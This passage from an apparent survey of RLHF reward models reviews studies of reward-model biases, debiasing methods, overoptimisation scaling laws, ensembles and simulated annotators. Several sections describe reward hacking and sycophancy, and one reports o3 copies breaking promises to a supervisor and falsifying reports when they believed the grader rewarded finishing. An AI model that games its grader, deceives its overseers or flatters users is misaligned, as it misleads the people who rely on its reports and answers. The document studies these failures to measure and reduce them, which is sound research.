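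*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two small OpenAssistant reward models, one trained on three datasets and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed the score. With HH-RLHF, the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The model trained without HH-RLHF already rewarded eloquence, so the bonus didn't originate in that dataset, but the comparison can't show whether it came from the other three datasets or from the base model.

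The model trained on HH-RLHF ranked 26% of that dataset's pairs against the human label, including 8% that the other model had ranked correctly. Much of this disagreement is probably noise. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where it had a preference, it agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models got wrong. But Revel and colleagues found signs of a bias when they had a language model rewrite a sample of responses in a different tone. When the preferred response became less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring the other response rose by 13%.

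### Five reward models under test

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for five biases in five reward models. Three were Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training procedure but start from different base models. The others were the Allen Institute for AI's Llama-based reward model and a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test for length bias, they needed responses that differed in length but not in correctness. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each of a set of school mathematics problems 100 times, and for each problem kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is short or long.

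None of the five models passed. The DeBERTa model usually chose the correct solution when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several of the newer models were instead more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the right one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Few people would choose a wrong answer to avoid a 477-word solution to a school problem, though they might reasonably dislike its length.

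Hedging also had a large effect. Across four sets of questions, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A sensible judge would rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers. All five reward models instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained with such a reward model would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

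The order of answer options also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28% across positions. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option, and each newer model favoured at least one position.

The test for sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, used only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own. The researchers then added a user's suggested answer to these questions. An ideal reward model would agree with every correct suggestion and no incorrect ones.

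| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

These figures also allow a rough comparison between the effects of the base model and of training. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models were trained the same way on different base models, and they differ by 7 points in how often they side with a wrong user. The Skywork and Allen Institute models built on Llama-3.1-8B differ by more than 27 points. Most of that gap probably comes from the training data and recipe, although each model faced a slightly different set of questions.

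The fifth bias is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses and calculated how probable each was under ten language models. A response that is much more probable under Qwen than under the other models reads like Qwen's writing. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, equivalent to 4% to 16% of the variation in how responses ranked. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests give, because the test did not control for quality, and responses that resemble a strong model's writing may be better.

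### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases without retraining. Just before a reward model scores a response, it represents the prompt and response as a list of thousands of numbers, h, called its activations. The score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The correction has three steps.

1. Collect the activations for two sets of responses that differ in one feature, such as long and short correct solutions to the same problems.
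2. Subtract the average of one set from the average of the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that represents the feature.
3. For each new response, replace h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p, and then calculate the score as usual.

If a response has a component of 4 along the length direction, and the reward model adds half a point for each unit, the correction subtracts 2 points. It needs no assumption about how score and length are related, and it can raise or lower the scores of long responses.

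The correction reduced the length bias on the mathematics problems. On RewardBench 2, which contains very different prompts, it cut the correlation between length and score in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Each model then preferred direct answers where it had ranked the answers correctly and hedged answers where it had not. The correction significantly reduced position bias in three models. With all the corrections applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

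The correction works for these biases because the feature lies mostly along one direction, which carries little other information relevant to the score. When the direction does carry such information, removing it makes the scores worse. In one test, researchers checked whether reward models gave higher scores to statements of high confidence when the model had the answer right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen3-8B Skywork model, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one, whose scores had reflected confidence more appropriately before the change.

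Sycophancy fails the same condition. Agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong produce similar activations, so removing the direction for agreement reduced both. The two differ in whether the user's claim is true, which a single direction for agreement doesn't capture. Fein and colleagues argue that the style signal is mixed with content and arises differently across prompts, so removing any single direction would not eliminate it.

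### Values inherited from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then looked up the ranks of words from a list psychologists use for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

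Across 54 versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered a medium effect. The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

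Those ten reward models also differed in their training data, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the same preference data with the same settings, and checked them every 1,000 steps. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed constant. The two language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even in the versions that had only been pretrained. This is good evidence that the reward models inherited the difference from the language models, because the preference labels were the same and the difference existed before the reward models were trained on them.

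More data weakens the effect. In these experiments, mitigating the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, far more than HelpSteer3 contains. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, although their training method deliberately preserved the base model's abilities as a language model and may have preserved its values too. The main measurements all concern one-word answers, so the size of the effect on a policy that writes paragraphs is uncertain.

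### How training amplifies sycophancy

A small bias in a proxy can become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how large for the KL-penalised objective introduced earlier. Take a prompt in which the user states a mistaken belief, and let g be 1 for a response that endorses the mistake and 0 for one that doesn't. Under the best policy for that objective, the share of endorsing responses changes by

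Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β)

where both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. Sycophancy therefore rises exactly when endorsing responses have a higher average e^(r/β) than correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, this comes down to whether their average reward is higher.

Suppose every response that endorses a mistake scores half a point more than every response that corrects it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to people choosing the endorsing response 62% of the time. If the starting policy endorses the mistake in half its responses, the trained policy does so in 62% of them with β = 1 and in 99% with β = 0.1. If the starting policy endorses it in only 1%, the trained policy does so in 60% with β = 0.1. If the starting policy never endorses the mistake, the trained policy won't either.

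The bias in the reward can come directly from the labels. Shapira and colleagues prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, endorsing responses get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing the endorsing response is positive. A few strong objections can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for endorsement. If people choose the endorsing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative and correcting responses get the higher average reward.

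To measure how often public reward models favor sycophantic responses, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong answer or a challenge. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made the selected answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

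Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will tend to favour answers that share it. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena both collected labels this way. If the conjecture is right, having someone else judge the answers should reduce the bias, but Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture.

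### Removing biases one at a time

Defenders of proxies can reply that developers can fix each of these biases as they find it. Dong and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with length, bold text, exclamation marks and two other features, and held them at their median values.

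They tested both methods on FsfairX, the reward model that Dong and colleagues released.

| Version of FsfairX | Accuracy when the preferred response is longer | When it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| With a length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |
| With neurons fixed | 95.3% | 78.0% |

The length penalty removed about half of the gap but slightly reduced accuracy on the other pairs. Fixing neurons avoided that loss but hardly changed the gap. For a Llama policy trained on the reward model's labels, fixing neurons raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.8% to 39.5%, while the length penalty raised it to 44.0%.

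Gaebler and colleagues replaced the single learned score with a weighted sum of 89 criteria, each scored separately by a language model. They drew the criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. When they estimated the weights from one model's rankings, sycophancy got a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. Because the weight was visible, they could change it, and the resulting policies were less swayed by whether a user claimed to like a text. This method cannot control behaviour that the criteria omit.

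All these methods correct for features that somebody has already identified. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing a proxy's bias towards one feature can push the policy towards another. Suppose a policy's answers vary in length and confidence, each with a variance of 1, and longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The proxy wrongly adds one point for each unit of length and one for each unit of confidence. If both traits are normally distributed and β = 1, training raises average confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because the reward for length favours longer answers, which tend to be less confident. If the developer removes the reward for length, training raises average confidence by 1, twice as much as before, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

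They found something similar in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, running each setting four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Response length (tokens) | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA (open questions) | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
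| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice scores held steady. But at the highest setting, the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly and was more confident in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that shortening an answer removes hedges, which reward models already penalise. They did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the result. Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose, so the penalty may have done harm in other ways. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

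They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. The same corrected reward model can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, because the outcome depends on which traits occur together in the starting policy's responses.

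One published correction for length cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But among responses to the same prompt, which are what training compares, three of four newer reward models ended up with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers. Fein and colleagues' method did better in the same test, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models. The two studies share several authors.

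To find out whether a correction worked, a developer therefore has to optimise against the corrected proxy, then measure the other traits and the true quality of the answers. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all of this. For open-ended requests, true quality usually means people's judgement, which the proxy was meant to replace.

### Biases that people share

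Another reply is that people have these biases too, so a proxy that reproduces them is an accurate substitute for human feedback. This is partly true for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people's labels favoured responses matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Arena voters also chose the longer response more than half the time, though longer responses may often have been better.

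There is less evidence about the other biases. Fein and colleagues tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether people would mark down a hedged correct answer or favour a particular model's style. Some of the biases conflict, so they can't all be human ones. On the same mathematics problems, the DeBERTa model rewarded wordiness and several newer models penalised it. Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models learned different values from identical labels, so at least one must have departed from what the labels recorded.

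Even a bias that people share doesn't support premise 3. People may choose an answer because it agrees with them and still want to know when they are wrong. Optimisation also makes the policy much more biased than the people it learned from. In the earlier example, raters chose the answer that endorsed a mistake 62% of the time, while the policy trained with β = 0.1 endorsed the mistake 99% of the time.

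## What happens when a policy is trained hard against a proxy

In the sycophancy example, training pushed so hard on a half-point bias that the raters' mild preference for agreement became near-certain agreement in the policy. Other errors in the proxy can grow the same way, and the harm depends on which responses it misjudges and how far training moves the policy towards them.

### What it costs to optimise the wrong score

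Write r* for a response's true score and r̂ for the proxy's. Among the policies a developer could train, let π* be the one with the highest average true score and π̂ the one with the highest average proxy score. The developer wants π* and gets π̂, so the loss is the difference between their average true scores. Adding and subtracting their average proxy scores splits the loss into three parts:

loss = [average of r* − r̂ over responses from π*] + [average of r̂ over π* − average of r̂ over π̂] + [average of r̂ − r* over responses from π̂]

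The middle part is never positive, because no available policy has a higher average proxy score than π̂. Dropping it leaves a limit on the loss:

loss ≤ [average of r* − r̂ over responses from π*] + [average of r̂ − r* over responses from π̂]

This is the bound given earlier for Dong and colleagues' recipe, without the allowance for unfinished training. A KL penalty doesn't change the argument, since the penalty for a given policy is the same under either score.

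Training doesn't change how much the proxy underrates the ideal policy's responses (the first term), but it increases how much the proxy overrates the trained policy's own responses (the second). This is because training favours responses with high proxy scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

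The best KL-penalised policy weights each of the starting policy's responses by e^(r̂/β), where r̂ is the proxy score. As the developer raises 1/β, the average of the true score r* changes at a rate equal to the covariance between r* and r̂ over the current policy's responses. Quality therefore improves while better responses tend to get higher proxy scores, stops improving when that correlation reaches zero, and falls when it turns negative. Quality can eventually fall even if the proxy ranks the starting policy's responses well.

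### Two proxies that fail in different ways

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) presents a model small enough to calculate exactly. The policy can write only five responses, and two proxies score different ones incorrectly.

| Response | Starting probability | True score | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
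| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting policy's average true score is 0.31, and its average proxy A score is 0.30. Best-of-8 sampling with proxy A raises the true score to 0.68, mostly by choosing response c more often. With 100 samples, the rare responses d and e appear often enough that one of them is selected nearly every time. The proxy score rises to 0.95, but the true score drops to 0.29, below the starting policy's. With even more samples, the policy returns response e almost every time, for a true score of 0.10.

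Proxy B scores the most common response too high, so the true score does not improve even at first. Best-of-2 cuts it to 0.18, and best-of-8 cuts it almost to zero.

An ordinary accuracy test would catch proxy B but miss proxy A. On random pairs of different responses from the starting policy, proxy A picks the better one 94% of the time and proxy B only 21%. The test misses proxy A because the responses it misjudges rarely appear in the sample. Under unlimited optimisation against proxy A, the policy always gives e instead of c and loses 0.8 points. The bound on this loss is 1.0, the sum of 0.1 for underrating c and 0.9 for overrating e.

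### The curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for testing. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model's score rose and fell.

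Two formulas fitted the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The gain in the gold model's score was

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α measures how much each step away from the starting policy helps, and β measures how fast that benefit wears off. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

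Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The KL divergence for best-of-n sampling is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples, n.

| Samples (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| About 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, sixteen samples give 90% of the possible gain, and losing all of it would take millions. Best-of-n with a modest n is therefore a fairly safe way to use a proxy whose errors are rare, as proxy A's are. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Under its formula, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it disappears, compared with half for best-of-n. The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, though, because reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

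Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they tolerated more optimisation. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Nvidia later saw the opposite with Nemotron 3 Ultra, where more capable policies increasingly exploited the reward model. Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, all far weaker than current models, so Nvidia's experience is probably the better guide today.

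### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in a proxy's scores isn't enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response whose proxy score is two points above the mean then has a true score one point above the mean, on average. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average.

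Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because the policy's responses become unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep rewarding longer responses long after the extra length stops helping.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, deliberately produced this effect by training policies with a reward equal to the number of words divided by 100. The score from a 34-billion-parameter gold model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell for the rest of training while the length reward kept climbing. Penalizing repetition made the fall smaller. When they also rewarded relevance, and stopped rewarding length on questions with a definite answer, the gold model's score rose throughout. The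 length-only reward was a good enough proxy at first, and its flaw mattered only after the policy had changed.

According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimisation also appears in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model, and sometimes appears before training has gone through the data once.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of dataset size. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one and test it with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those pairs. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true score achieved with any amount of optimisation.

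The gain at that peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, increasing M from 100,000 to a million raises the gain by only about 10%. The same pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gain grows slowly under either one.

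The result comes with a proof for a simplified case in which the true scores of responses are independent and normally distributed. No method of using M comparisons can then gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true scores, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can only exploit what the comparisons reveal, so moving further than about log(pM) brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the dataset justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

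These figures are optimistic for open datasets. Every label came from the gold model, so a larger dataset always brought the proxy closer to the true score, but adding votes that share a bias would not. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

### Stopping early and hedging

The simplest remedy is to optimise less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It reduced how far the policy moved from its starting point, but did not improve the true score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

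Limiting how far the policy moves helps most with a flaw like proxy A's, which does damage only after the policy has moved a long way, and much less with a flaw like proxy B's. Wahi also optimised a family of policies that could shift probability only along one fixed pattern. The true score ended at 0.60 under proxy A, almost twice the starting value, but at 0.04 under proxy B.

KL divergence isn't a reliable measure of danger either. In another of Wahi's examples, three responses start out equally likely, and the proxy overrates only the second. A policy that shifts towards the first response reaches a KL divergence of 0.28, yet the proxy's average overrating of its responses falls from 0.33 to 0.15. A policy that shifts slightly towards the second reaches a KL divergence of only 0.013, but the average overrating rises to 0.40.

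The proxy's score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the peak from a sample of responses whose proxy and true scores are both known. It can set the n in best-of-n, or the temperature λ in a softer version that picks each sampled response with a probability proportional to e^(λr̂), where r̂ is the proxy's score. With a low λ, this version hedges by sometimes choosing a response other than the top-scoring one. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, hedging raised the true score by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

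Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four ways true quality can change as optimisation against a proxy increases: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Each has at most one turning point, which makes the best setting easy to search for. A developer can rely on this only if true quality does change direction at most once as the proxy's score rises. A proxy with several unrelated flaws could produce more than one peak.

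HedgeTune needs true scores only once, for calibration. A developer without annotators could get them from a stronger reward model or a prompted judge, but the policy would then stop where that score peaks, which may not be where human approval peaks. Dong and colleagues had people make this check.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Another approach is to make the proxy less generous when its score is doubtful. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, differing only in their random starting values and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores in three ways. Suppose two responses get these scores:

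| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Response 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The mean ranks response 2 first because of one outlying score. The other two methods rank response 1 first, so a policy trained with either gains little from exploiting the errors of a single ensemble member.

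Coste and colleagues tested these methods with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels at random. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation and improved the final score by up to about 70% over a single reward model. Averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

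These are good results against random errors, which tend to differ between members of the ensemble, but shared errors are harder to catch. If all five reward models overrate agreement by half a point, the lowest score is also half a point too high, and the error adds nothing to the variance. Coste and colleagues' reward models shared a dataset and a base model, the two main sources of the biases that proxies pick up. The label noise was random, so the experiment doesn't show how an ensemble would handle labels biased in one direction.

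Running five reward models during training is also expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model. They use the list of numbers, e, that represents a response in its last layer, and calculate

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where M summarises the same lists for every response in the training data, and b sets the width of the confidence range. The result is small for responses that resemble the training data and large for those that don't. In the simplest case, with a regularising constant of 1, a feature that appeared 9,999 times gives U = b/100, while one that appeared three times gives U = b/2.

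Training then uses the least favourable reward function within the confidence range. Zhang and colleagues apply this caution to the policy's average response instead of penalising each response separately, which they prove is less pessimistic. Policies trained this way did well in human-assisted evaluations on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries. The theory behind the uncertainty estimate assumes an infinitely wide neural network, so the evidence for real models comes mainly from these experiments.

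A measure of unfamiliarity would help with proxy A, whose errors are on responses that rarely occur. It would do little about proxy B, which is wrong about half of the starting policy's responses, or about Arena voters' dislike of refusals, which a proxy can learn with high confidence.

### Relabelling with the same proxy and with new human labels

Relabelling fresh responses with the same reward model, as Dong and colleagues did, keeps the training data up to date with the policy but cannot correct the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model scores one of two equally good responses one point too high. If it labels many such pairs by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, it will choose the overrated response 73% of the time, and a new reward model trained on those labels will learn the same one-point gap. People would choose each response about half the time, so training on their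 labels would shrink the gap towards zero.

More rounds of relabelling don't change this, because a frozen proxy's labels can't take into account what people think of the new responses. Relabelling only helps the policy pursue the proxy's score more effectively, which improves quality until it peaks and reduces it afterwards.

New human labels, by contrast, provide evidence about the responses the policy writes now, which are the ones that count in the second term of the bound. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a developer divides a distance d into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels at each stage, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k. A single stage would gain βd at the distance where it peaks, and dividing that distance into four stages would add another 1.4βd. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, and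 it cannot hold for unlimited k.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds with small models. In each round, the current policy wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested.

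Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting from the original policy in each round was also safer, because a policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover. The gold model stood in for human annotators, so the experiment shows the value of new labels from the model that defines the true reward, but not how much real annotators would add.

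Premise 3 therefore holds only for a limited amount of optimisation, and sometimes, as with proxy B, for none. A developer can raise the limit with a larger proxy, more data or a conservative ensemble. To find the limit, the developer needs evidence of quality from outside the proxy, and to correct the proxy's mistakes, new labels from the people it is supposed to represent.

### Policies that learn what their grader wants

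In the experiments above, the policies drifted towards whatever scored well without needing to understand the proxy. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might stop holding if a policy became capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but they thought their own models were too weak to do this.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for an early form of this in OpenAI's o3. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model can behave exactly like one whose goal is to help, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained copies of o3 on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards something different from what users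 or developers want. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another was taught the reverse.

They then gave the copies a programming task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

| Stage of o3's reinforcement learning | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
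|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on the preferences it attributed to the grader. The same happened in a second test, where a model could complete its task only by falsifying reports. On matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, its behaviour changed much less during training, so the increase was largely specific to the grader.

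This is strong evidence about short programming tasks and about one training run, which included no safety training. It is weaker evidence about learned preference models, because the documents described an automatic grader for code. Such programming tasks often contain clear signs of what the grader checks, like visible tests. Ordinary conversations usually lack these signs. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

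There are still reasons to expect something similar with a learned proxy. A policy can raise its score under almost any judge by working out what that judge rewards, and the definition of reward-seeking explicitly includes reward models. In a 2025 experiment cited by Højmark and colleagues, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained models on documents about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly. This shows that a model can act on beliefs about a reward model, but not that ordinary preference training leads it to form such beliefs.

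If preference training does have this effect, a policy could exploit a flaw in the proxy without first finding it by trial and error. Quality might then fall more suddenly than Gao and colleagues' curves suggest. A developer could check by repeating the o3 test at several points in a policy's preference training, using documents that describe the preference model rather than a code grader.

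## Learned models as simulated people in research

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation without paying annotators by using a gold model in place of people throughout. Other researchers use learned models in the same way to compare training methods, which requires less of the model than training a product does. A developer who trains a chatbot on a proxy's labels needs people to like the finished policy, but a researcher comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling only needs to know which would do better with human labels. The simulated labels can be wrong about many pairs, and the policies trained on them can be poor, as long as the methods rank in the same order as they would with people.

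### AlpacaFarm's thirteen annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator of human feedback and tested it against people. Its 13 simulated annotators were three OpenAI models given different prompts and examples. One prompt asked for a preference for long answers and another for short ones. During training, the software replaced half of the annotators' choices with random ones, which reversed a quarter of the labels. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with about $300 for labels from crowdworkers.

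To validate the simulator, the team used several methods to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on simulated labels and had the simulator judge the results. They then repeated the process with human labels and human judges. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
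| Fine-tuning on best-of-n responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the supervised models, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. The figure usually quoted is 0.98, which includes models that the team didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. Almost any judge would rank those two correctly. Only four methods in the table learn from preference labels, and the simulator put them all in the right order, which a random ranking would do one time in 24. This is encouraging, but the test is small, and the simulator's gap between PPO and best-of-n was no larger than the uncertainty in each figure.

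A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people at least as well as the whole pool did, but it was a worse simulator. With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation against the reward model increased, and the pool reproduced this pattern. With the single prompt, win rates never fell, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result.

Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse, which gives the policy more errors to exploit. In their measurements, one annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people, 43% for the pool with reversed labels, and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. In best-of-n tests, reversing labels produced most of the overoptimisation, while the pool without reversals showed none.

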